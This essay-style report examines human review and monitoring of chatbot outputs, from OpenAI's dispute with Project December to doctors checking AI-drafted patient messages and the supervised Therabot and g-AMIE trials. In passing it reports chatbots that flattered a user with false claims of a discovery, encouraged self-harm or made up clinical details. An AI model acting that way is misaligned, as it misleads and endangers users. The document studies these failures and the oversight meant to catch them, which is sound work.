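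Project December became popular after the Chronicle published Barbeau's story in July 2021, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that within days of the article OpenAI raised concerns that people could make racist or overtly sexual bots. By Rohrer's account, the company wanted the site to record and monitor all conversations and flag some of them. It gave the examples of a depressed user who asks a bot whether to commit suicide and is told to go ahead, and a voter who asks whom to vote for.

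Rohrer refused, mainly because he considered such monitoring a gross violation of his users' privacy. He also said it was "laughable" to think these chatbots could be dangerous, though he had earlier told the Chronicle that GPT-3 was "potentially dangerous". Most of what is known about the dispute comes from Rohrer, because OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from The Register, the news site that broke the story.

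On 1 September 2021 Rohrer announced that OpenAI had sent him Samantha's "death sentence" by email. Users could no longer talk to GPT-3 characters on the site. Samantha continued for a while on weaker models, until Rohrer decided to shut it down. In a post of 11 September, quoted by Gadgets 360 (2021), he claimed that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any matching accounts. Users lost the chance to bring back the same character with the more capable model, but they did not lose years of shared history, because Project December already ended each bot when its credits ran out and erased its memory of the chat.

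OpenAI asked Rohrer for something closer to review after messages were sent, not for a person to approve each one. Such review would not have stopped the first harmful reply, but without it nobody would know that a user was in trouble. The example of the depressed user also seems more plausible now. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) notes that families have filed several wrongful death lawsuits against chatbot companies, including OpenAI, over suicides that followed long chatbot conversations.

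### Rules for public posts and open models

AI21, an Israeli developer of language models, let customers launch applications without approval, but its *Responsible use* prohibited automatically posting a model's output to any public website or platform where more than 100 people might see it. A customer could run a bot in a seven-person Slack channel, but a Twitter bot needed a human to check each tweet. The rule exempted private conversations, so a customer service bot could talk to any number of people one at a time. AI21 still had the rule in August 2024.

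Reviewing a public post costs much less per reader than reviewing a private chat, which helps justify the exemption. If a reviewer earns $15 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each message, each review costs 12.5 cents. That is about a thousandth of a cent per reader for a post read by 10,000 people, but the full 12.5 cents for a message in a private chat. People who come across a public post also haven't chosen to talk to a bot. Still, an exempt bot that insults one customer in 1,000 will insult 1,000 people if it talks to a million.

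A rule like AI21's would have covered the public replies that Tay and Grok posted directly to Twitter or X, but not Brooks's private conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI had similar concerns about public text. In February 2021 it clarified that it did not allow tweet and Instagram generators, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Its *Sharing & publication policy* asked people to review each output by hand before sharing it.

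EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, could only give advice. In 2021 it released GPT-J, a raw model with 6 billion parameters that anyone could download. The model's documentation, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, warns that it is hard to predict how GPT-J will respond to a prompt and that "offensive content may occur without warning". EleutherAI therefore recommends having a human curate or filter the outputs before releasing them, both to remove undesirable content and to improve quality. (The group has revised the page since 2021, as it now compares GPT-J with ChatGPT.)

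Rohrer had connected GPT-J to Project December by the time of his podcast interview. OpenAI could refuse to serve him, but EleutherAI could not make him or anyone else follow its recommendation. Strict rules for one company's model may lead some developers to switch to a weaker model that nobody monitors.

### The case for putting a person in between

The general argument for reviewing each output before sending it runs as follows:

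1. Nobody can list in advance everything a model might write.
2. Tests before release will miss some rare failures.
3. Automatic filters will let some harmful replies through.
4. Some of those replies will cause harm that nobody can undo.
5. A person should therefore check each reply before it reaches a reader.

Good evidence supports the premises. Even a single sentence has more possible versions than anyone could read, and small tests usually miss rare failures. Filters block some acceptable text and miss some harmful text. OpenAI (2021) said it prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. Some harm is irreversible, as when Alex Taylor died on the same day he told ChatGPT about his plans.

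But the conclusion also depends on two further assumptions, that reviewers would notice the harmful replies and that review is worth its cost. The first is doubtful, since even doctors miss errors in the AI-drafted messages they check. The premise about irreversible harm also applies only to some uses. A looping list of constellations does no lasting damage, so the argument supports reviewing medical advice much more strongly than reviewing small talk.

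A simple formula shows how these factors interact. Let p be the probability that a reply is harmful, d the share of harmful replies that the reviewer catches, H the average harm from one that gets through and c the cost of checking a reply. Review is worthwhile if:

p × d × H > c

If a review costs 12.5 cents and the reviewer catches 80% of harmful replies, the harm would need to exceed these amounts:

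| Harmful replies | Harm per reply at which review pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,560 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $156,000 |

Assigning a monetary value to an insult or a suicide is crude, but the pattern does not depend on the exact amounts. EleutherAI's recommendation makes sense for a raw model that often writes something offensive. As models improve, checking every reply becomes harder to justify, except where a single failure can be very serious. The calculation also leaves out good replies that a reviewer mistakenly holds back.

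In their 2021 paper on conversational AI, Dinan and colleagues offered broader advice, proposing that researchers define a model's intended use and audience before releasing it, imagine what harm it could do, test for that harm and consult people outside the team. The team can then set policies to limit the harm, disclose the known risks and use feedback to improve the model. Much of the human judgement happens before release, when the team can still choose a smaller audience or keep the model private. As with any test, the weakness is that the team can look only for harms it has thought of.

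Some recent researchers favour narrower systems. With both the answer-closed design of Aydin, Williams and colleagues and the rule-based medical chatbots that Marsfeldt and colleagues discuss, reviewers do their work before launch, so nobody has to wait for approval during a conversation.

In a recent example of what can happen without such limits, the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, held an open-ended conversation about mental health with each of five popular "therapist" or "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. Its main concerns included weak guardrails and sycophancy. The conversations show that unsupervised bots were available in a role that normally requires years of training and a licence, though five are too few to show how often such bots fail.

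### Replies to the argument

Having a person check each reply for 12.5 cents would have made Rohrer's service about five times as expensive. He sold 1,000 credits for $5, and 100 credits bought about 16 replies from GPT-3, so each reply cost roughly 3 cents. Barbeau spent 1,000 credits on his simulation, enough for about 160 replies at that rate. Reviewing them would have taken 80 minutes and cost $20.

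A filter could reduce the amount of human review by sending only suspicious replies to a person. But the reviewer would then depend on the filter, and the original argument for human review was that filters miss some failures. This compromise works best where failures have recognisable warning signs.

GPT-3 usually answered Rohrer's users within a few seconds. Waiting 30 seconds or more for a human to review each reply would ruin most casual conversations, and an operator would have needed a reviewer on duty at 3 a.m., when Barbeau began his. The delay could also be dangerous, for example if a person in distress had to wait in a queue for a good reply. It matters much less for a public post or a letter.

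Rohrer told The Register that talking to a bot is "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person is involved and nobody can judge the user. People may tell a machine things they would never tell a stranger, and a human reviewer would be a stranger reading them. This is the strongest objection to reviewing personal chats, though the chats were never completely private, because every message passed through Rohrer's software and, for GPT-3 characters, OpenAI's servers.

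A company that approves only clear, narrow purposes will exclude uses that nobody has thought of yet, including some good ones. Rohrer did not design Project December for grief, and he was surprised when Barbeau used it that way. Such a policy may also discourage people from trying. In another forum thread, *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, a developer had an idea for a storytelling app but did not want to build it without some assurance, because they thought OpenAI treated all chatbots as high-risk.

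However, one man's experience is weak evidence that simulating the dead helps people in general. Rohrer's wife had thought of the same use a month earlier but didn't tell him, because she knew he would try it. She worried that a business built on it would exploit people's grief.

Rohrer also argued that consenting adults should be free to choose what they talk about with a machine. That is a good reason to allow conversations with a rude or frightening character if the user knows what to expect. It is less convincing when the bot misleads the user. Brooks chose to talk to ChatGPT, but he did not agree to be told for three weeks that he had made a world-changing discovery.

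The last objection to human review is that developers should fix the model instead of paying people to catch its mistakes. When OpenAI ended its waiting list in November 2021, it cited new models that were better at following instructions. Training models as assistants has since made them much less likely to respond abusively to harmless prompts. But training can also introduce problems, as OpenAI found when its reliance on user approval made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Developers who rely on training still need to find out what went wrong, which usually requires people or programs to read at least some conversations.

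### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI relaxed its access rules over about a year. When it dropped the waiting list in November 2021, it still reviewed applications before launch. In August 2022 it offered developers a free program that flags hateful, sexual or violent text and text that promotes self-harm. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) describes the program as using AI to "assist with human supervision of these systems". From 25 October developers no longer had to wait for approval, and on 9 November OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications. It would instead look for violations using both automated and manual methods.

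Three weeks later, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. Anyone could talk to its model about almost anything, only 15 months after the company had cut off Samantha. OpenAI had not changed its position on monitoring, however. Albergotti (2022), in *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques*, reported two weeks after the launch that OpenAI used both its own staff and outsiders to monitor content. This was roughly what Rohrer had refused to do with his chatbot.

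The harms on OpenAI's early list, including encouragement of self-harm, occurred once open-ended chatbots became common. The old review might not have prevented them, since a reviewer who watched a two-minute video could not have foreseen what happened to Brooks over 300 hours. The monitoring that replaced that review was better suited to such cases, but in May 2025 OpenAI's investigators were not yet looking for psychological distress.

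The companies have also made customers responsible for much of the checking. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made customers solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs were accurate and appropriate, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". Anthropic's terms, which Amazon reproduces in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, similarly leave customers to decide where human review is appropriate. This makes sense to the extent that a hospital knows more about its patients than OpenAI does. But a small developer may lack the expertise and money to review anything, and the terms do not specify a minimum level of review.

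OpenAI's current usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026. They do not require a person to approve replies in ordinary conversation, and most developers need no permission to launch a chatbot. Services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's approval, but applications that only use a model for their own features do not, so a new Project December could probably launch without a review. It would still be subject to monitoring, since OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states that the company uses automated tools and human review to monitor activity on its services.

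The policies do bar customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, law, employment, credit and policing. The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), referred only to high-stakes "decisions". The new version also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or safety, so it better suits models that carry out tasks as well as give advice.

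Customers also may not offer a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They may not imply that the AI has professional credentials, a rule aimed at the Impostor effect. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary of the 2025 version by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that Anthropic had announced similar changes that August. Some governments also legally require human involvement.

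OpenAI's policies do not specify what "appropriate involvement" or "human review" means in practice. A doctor who rewrites every draft and a doctor who approves each one after a two-second glance might both claim to comply, although only the first is likely to catch a wrong dose.

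## Doctors who check AI-drafted messages to patients

In many hospitals, trained professionals already review AI-drafted messages before sending them and are responsible for what they send. Patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure messaging service connected to their medical records. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that the number of messages patients write rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. More than 100 health systems now use generative AI to help staff answer them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

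### How a draft becomes a reply

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system at a Dutch university hospital. Software sorts each message into general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. It combines the instructions for that category with the message and details from the patient's record, such as age, allergies and upcoming appointments. GPT-4 then drafts a reply at temperature 0. The doctor sees the message and the draft, and chooses to start from the draft or a blank page. The system does not let anyone send a draft without reviewing it first.

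Some drafts would be dangerous without that review. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study of 100 invented questions from cancer patients. GPT-4 wrote the questions, an oncologist edited them for realism, and GPT-4 drafted an answer to each. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered questions themselves, then edited drafts. They gave 156 ratings, since some cases went to two doctors. In 11 ratings (7.1%) the doctor saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was. Hospitals have newer models now, so these rates are out of date.

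The edited replies stayed close to the drafts. The doctors' own answers averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Doctors also agreed more with each other on the content of their answers when they worked from drafts. Their agreement score rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suspected that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own.

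### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether doctors catch errors. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI drafts to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
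- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 doctors would catch four errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the one involving a child.

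Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four of the 20 doctors must have edited each draft and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat edits as proof that a doctor checked the medical content.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, 95% found the drafts helpful and 75% considered them safe to use.

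This was a small simulation, and doctors may be more careful when a real patient could die. All the participants worked from drafts, so the result does not show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without them. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Serious errors are probably less common in practice, which gives doctors less reason to stay alert.

### Why plausible errors get through

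Doctors can show automation bias without being lazy. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft by GPT-4o, or telling GPT-4o what to change. When the surgeons edited the drafts themselves, they changed only 34 of the 144. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said that such answers "can manipulate our thinking".

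The surgeons did catch some errors, including one draft's claim that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye and another's instruction to fast for six hours when two would do. They took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 28 to handle a draft. The drafts they edited took 50 seconds, which implies about 21 seconds for those they left alone. Nearly all the time saved came from unedited drafts, so surgeons in a hurry had a reason to leave drafts unchanged.

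Omissions can also be harder to see than other errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-written medical notes, points out that the reader has to recognise what is absent. The blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts both failed by omission. The surgeons' editing habits would have helped little with such drafts, since the surgeons deleted text in 39 places and added new content in only 14.

Rare errors are even harder to catch. Biro and colleagues note that complacency increases with a system's reliability. If a doctor handles 20 drafts a day and 5% are harmful, the doctor sees about one harmful draft a day. If 0.1% are harmful, the doctor sees one about every 50 working days, after approving about a thousand good drafts that each make checking seem like a waste of time.

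Review can work well when errors are frequent and visible. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are often easier to spot than an error in a fluent message about a stomach virus.

### The errors that remain

If a share h of drafts is harmful and reviewers catch a share d of those, the share of harmful replies that still reach patients is:

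remaining = h × (1 − d)

If 5% of drafts are harmful and reviewers catch 60% of them, 2% of the replies are still harmful. The table shows the result for other values, including the catch rate of one third from the Biro simulation with doctors.

| Harmful drafts | Share caught | Harmful replies per 1,000 sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20 |
| 5% | 33% | 33 |
| 1% | 60% | 4 |
| 1% | 33% | 7 |
| 1% | None | 10 |

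The last row bears on whether to improve the model or the review. A better model may make doctors less vigilant, which would reduce the benefit but not cancel it in this example. Even if doctors caught nothing, a model with 1% harmful drafts would do less damage than one with 5% and a reviewer who catches 60% of them.

Nobody has a reliable value of h, the share of drafts that are harmful, for current systems. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, by a different team (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), reports that a doctor at Stanford found errors in 57 of 100 drafts. But the team had deliberately included extra drafts that its software had flagged, and its list of errors includes faults such as a lack of empathy, so h must be a good deal lower in ordinary use.

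The table also assumes that doctors use every draft. At NYU Langone Health, clinicians started from the draft in only 19.4% of cases, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would lead to 194 replies based on them. If h is 5%, about ten of those replies would start from harmful drafts, and a reviewer who catches 60% would miss about four. The true number might be lower, because doctors presumably reject the worst drafts first. Ignoring a draft is a crude but effective form of review, although a doctor who has read it may still remember its diagnosis.

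### Time and edits in real clinics

Hospitals bought these systems mainly to save time, but the early results were disappointing. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that clinicians in a Stanford pilot used 20% of drafts and spent as long on their messages as before, though they reported less exhaustion. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024), a randomised study in San Diego, found that physicians spent longer reading, replied no faster and wrote longer messages.

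The Dutch hospital's figures show where the time goes. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 doctors sent 919 messages. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but only a quarter of all the messages kept a substantial part of it. These are the median times:

| Step | Blank page | Substantial part of the draft kept |
|---|---|---|
| From reading the message to starting the reply | 34 s | 53 s |
| Writing | 88 s | 74 s |
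| Total | 157 s | 153 s |

The doctors wrote faster with a draft but first had to read it, and the difference in total time was not statistically significant. NYU's clinicians did slightly better, taking a median of 331 seconds when they used a draft and 355 when they did not.

The largest study covers 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical center. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, reports that adoption of the tool was associated with an 8.6% increase in the time patients waited for an answer. When a clinician used a draft, the wait was 29.5% shorter. Both findings can be true if clinicians mostly use drafts for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Total after-hours work did not change significantly. Clinicians who used drafts answered fewer daytime questions about test results after hours but more of the messages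 that arrived in the evening, perhaps because having a draft makes it tempting to reply from home.

Editing takes a long time partly because the drafts say the wrong things. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with replies by expert clinicians who had time to write good ones. Drafts by three small models without special training contained on average 26% of what the experts had written, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the experts' replies. The models were particularly bad at asking patients for more information. The team estimated the amount of editing from the texts and did not time anyone. Doctors also differ in what they would write, so a poor match is not always an error.

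Timothy Burdick, a doctor on that team, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But in *Writing patient messages with AI* (Today's Hospitalist), he says a doctor who has to change 75% of a message may be better off starting from scratch.

In live use, doctors edit much more than they did in the simulations. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a hospital study in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no changes. This suggests that the simulations exaggerate how readily doctors send drafts unchanged. It is weaker evidence about how many errors doctors miss, since participants in the Biro study often edited a draft without fixing its errors. The field studies from the Netherlands, NYU and Columbia measured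 use and speed, not the errors that reached patients.

### When doctor and draft do worse together

A doctor with a draft could do better than either the doctor or the model alone, because each may catch what the other misses. For that, the doctor has to overrule the draft when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. If reviewers also spoil a share s of the good drafts, the share of harmful replies becomes:

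h × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × s

Review makes the replies safer only if h × d is larger than (1 − h) × s, where h is the share of drafts that are harmful, d is the share of harmful drafts the reviewer catches, and s is the share of good drafts the reviewer spoils. If 5% of drafts are harmful and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about one good draft in 32. If only 0.1% are harmful and the catch rate is the same, the limit is about one in 1,700. A mediocre reviewer could therefore make an excellent model's replies less safe.

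A doctor who checks AI drafts can send more harmful replies than one who works alone. Suppose a doctor working alone would send a harmful reply 2% of the time. If 5% of AI drafts are harmful and the doctor catches a third of those, 3.3% of the replies sent will be harmful, even if the doctor never makes any good drafts harmful.

Experiments have had mixed results. In Sharma and colleagues' study, other surgeons rated 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of those based on directly edited drafts. The drafts apparently helped, perhaps because the surgeons' own answers were so short that they left things out. But no one rated the drafts before editing, so the study can't show whether the surgeons made them safer. Hu and colleagues describe a test with 13 retina specialists in which specialists working with AI gave the best information, but GPT-3.5 alone scored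 higher than they did on empathy.

More worryingly, GPT-4's drafts in the Boston study were less likely than the doctors' own answers to tell patients to come in for an examination, and the edited replies resembled the drafts. The doctors may have given better advice on this point without help. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes a recent paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, which argues that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots add up instead of cancelling out.

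### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that weak oversight can be worse than useless. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the job these policies give them, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. An agency can adopt a controversial tool, point to the human in charge and avoid the question of whether the tool is good enough. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

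He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

Green wrote about decisions such as who gets a government benefit, but a similar issue arises in hospitals. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues state that their system falls outside the EU's rules for medical devices because it has no medical purpose and does not support clinical decisions. They add that a clinician always reviews its output. They also took their results as a sign of "safe use", although they did not count the errors that doctors left in. If Chen and colleagues are right that doctors adopt the model's assessment, the system does influence clinical decisions. Chen's group therefore wanted hospitals to evaluate language models as rigorously as software that counts as a medical device.

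A defender of review can answer that catching a third of the harmful drafts is better than catching none, which is true if the hospital would use the drafts either way. Green's objection applies when the promise of review persuades the hospital to use them, or to accept a worse model than it otherwise would. His demand for evidence seems reasonable in both cases, and a hospital could meet it at modest cost by running a test like Biro and colleagues' on its own staff.

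Removing the doctor is not the obvious alternative either. Burdick says he can't foresee a time when a portal answers patients without a clinician.

### Designs that help reviewers

Reviewers might catch more errors if the software showed them where to look. The Stanford team built a program that finds up to five similar past messages and the replies clinicians sent, then has a language model use them to judge the new draft. On 100 drafts, it found 59 of the 102 errors that a doctor had marked. Without the past messages, it found only 30. It also raised 75 false alarms. It flagged 307 of 1,570 drafts, so a doctor with 20 drafts a day would see warnings on about four.

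The team measured the program's accuracy but not its effect on doctors. A rough calculation shows what that effect might be. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are harmful, a doctor who catches a third of them misses 33. If the program flags 58% of the harmful drafts, and the doctor catches 90% of those and a third of the rest, the doctor misses 17. However, doctors may come to treat a draft without a warning as safe. If they stop checking such drafts altogether, they miss 24, a much smaller improvement.

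How doctors edit drafts also matters. In Sharma and colleagues' study, surgeons who gave GPT-4o instructions for revising the draft instead of editing it themselves changed 35.4% of the answers, compared with 23.6% for direct editing, and other surgeons rated the results as slightly less likely to cause harm. But each changed answer took 85 seconds, longer than writing one from scratch, and the model sometimes misapplied an instruction.

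A hospital can also plant test errors among the real drafts, much as airport security inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If one draft in 20 contains a planted error, a doctor regularly finds something wrong even when real errors are rare. The hospital also learns its doctors' catch rate, d in the formula above. Twenty planted errors are too few to judge one doctor, because a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. A thousand planted errors spread over 50 doctors would narrow the margin for the whole group to about three points. The software would have to stop any planted error that a doctor missed, and the tests would take up some of the time the drafts were supposed to save. The effect of planted errors on doctors who review messages is still unknown.

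Warnings inside the draft are less promising. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (2024) notes that developers restrict how confidently a model gives medical information, partly to limit automation bias, and that this may be why doctors found more of the drafts unhelpful. A vague draft does little harm by itself, but the doctor has to rewrite it.

Asking doctors to rate a message's urgency before they see the draft might work better. This would take a few seconds and address the most common harmful fault in the Boston study. A doctor who has just marked a message as an emergency would be less likely to approve advice about a stomach virus.

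All of these designs depend on the doctor having time to think. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports Green's point that human overseers often work to "a tight schedule". The Dutch paper cites estimates of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes a day, or two and a half minutes per message. If the number of messages doubled but the time stayed the same, a doctor would have 75 seconds for each. Even the shortest drafts at the Dutch hospital took a median of 117 seconds to read, edit and send.

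Hospitals could save doctors time by having AI draft fewer messages, as the NYU team suggests, and by improving the drafts that waste the most time. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study in which messages interpreting medical findings took doctors the longest each, but frequent corrections to scheduling details took the most time in total. A hospital that connected its drafts to an accurate appointment calendar could spare doctors many of those corrections and leave them more time for messages in which an error could kill someone.

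## Trials in which clinicians supervised a chatbot: Therabot and AMIE

If a doctor has to approve every message, patients wait longer for answers. Two research teams have tried letting a chatbot talk to patients directly while clinicians supervise it. Dartmouth College's Therabot provides psychotherapy, and staff read its replies after it sends them. Google's AMIE asks patients about their symptoms, and in one version a doctor must approve individual advice before patients receive it.

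### The Therabot trial

The psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz started work on Therabot in 2019. Jacobson describes two early failures in Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), a podcast interview. One model, trained on posts from peer support forums, responded to a message about depression by saying that it was depressed too and wanted its life to be over. Another, trained on videos for student therapists, said "Mm-hm" and soon blamed the user's mother, whom the user had not mentioned. Only about one in ten of its replies was acceptable. The team then wrote its own example dialogues and had a second expert check each one. This work took more than 100 people over 100,000 hours and raised the share of acceptable replies to about nine in ten.

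*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, appeared in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. It describes a trial of 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could still use it without prompts for another four.

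After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). These figures compare users with their own starting point, and some would have improved anyway. The fairer test is against the waiting list, and Therabot users improved significantly more in all three groups. Researchers usually express such a difference as an effect size:

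effect size = (average improvement with treatment − average improvement without) / standard deviation

If users improved by 8 points, people on the waiting list improved by 4 and the standard deviation was 5, the effect size would be 0.8, which by convention is large. Jacobson calls the trial's effect sizes "really large" and comparable to those of the best in-person therapy. But no group in the trial saw a therapist, so he is comparing results across studies. People on a waiting list also know they are not getting the treatment, which can make any treatment look better. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, describes the results as encouraging but calls for larger trials that compare chatbots with an active alternative.

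Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. Some nicknamed it "Thera" and wrote just to check in on it.

### Who read the messages

Therabot sent its replies without waiting for approval. Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that trained clinicians and researchers reviewed the replies and contacted the user if one was inappropriate, for example because it gave medical advice. Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*.

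A separate program checked for signs of a crisis. When it found any, the user saw a flashing button that could connect them to emergency services or a crisis line, and a staff member called or texted them. Therabot continued the chat in the meantime, even with users who refused to answer the phone. Jacobson preferred this to ending the chat because a person in danger would at least still be in a conversation. The program also raised false alarms, such as when someone discussed death without intending to act on it.

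Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times to protect a user's safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot. About 101 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. Staff made one correction for every 2,000 or so messages and one safety intervention for every seven or so users, though some users may have needed more than one. If just 1% of replies had been poor, there would have been about 260 poor replies. Either the model had become much better since the early evaluations, or staff corrected only the clearest mistakes.

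Everyone who used Therabot had this protection, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it. Nobody knows how many of the 15 safety interventions prevented harm, because the button or the chatbot alone might have prevented it. A phone call from a clinician may also have helped some people feel better. The trial was too small to reliably detect rare serious harm. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm, there would be about a 90% chance of no cases among 106 users. Heinz concluded that no generative chatbot was ready to work "fully autonomously in mental health".

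Alan, a French telehealth service, used stricter live monitoring for its medical chatbot, Mo. According to *Conversational Medical AI* (2024), a general practitioner had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, and could hide a message or take over the conversation. The doctor then read the whole exchange and checked in with the patient. Patients could still act on bad advice before a doctor reviewed it.

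### AMIE: questions first, advice later

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tried to avoid both the risky first message and the need for a doctor to be present. Their system, a version of AMIE called g-AMIE, may ask a patient anything relevant but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test or referral for that patient. It has four main parts:

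- A dialogue agent takes the patient's history, asks further questions to test its list of possible diagnoses, and summarises what it has heard so that the patient can correct it.
- A guardrail agent checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if necessary, up to three times.
- A note-writing agent turns the conversation into a standard medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
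- A web page called the clinician cockpit shows all this to a doctor, who can edit it and then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but said it could not discuss specific possibilities. The patient had to wait for the doctor's message to find out.

The team tested g-AMIE in 60 invented cases with actors as patients. The actors repeated each case by text with two comparison groups, who had to follow the same rules. One was made up of 20 early-career primary care doctors. The other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who treat patients in the United States, often under a doctor's supervision. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent doctors rated the results.

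| Result | g-AMIE | Doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall result after review rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

The comparison favoured g-AMIE because doctors normally tell patients what they think during a consultation, and these doctors had no training in withholding their views or working by text. The table is therefore better evidence that g-AMIE can do this unusual job than that it is a better clinician.

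The overseeing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits to the human clinicians' notes helped more often, perhaps because those notes left more room for improvement. As the previous section showed, a reviewer who spoils good drafts can cancel out the benefit of catching bad ones, and that seems to have happened with the diagnoses here. The reviewers did consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up, and they improved its follow-up plans. Vedadi and colleagues point out that they had given the reviewers no special training, and that reviewers and raters may have disagreed about what a note was for.

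Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving might be smaller in a clinic, where doctors talk to patients instead of typing. In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (2025), Stutz and Harris also report that g-AMIE's long notes slowed the reviewers down and that they found the work mentally demanding.

### AMIE with real patients

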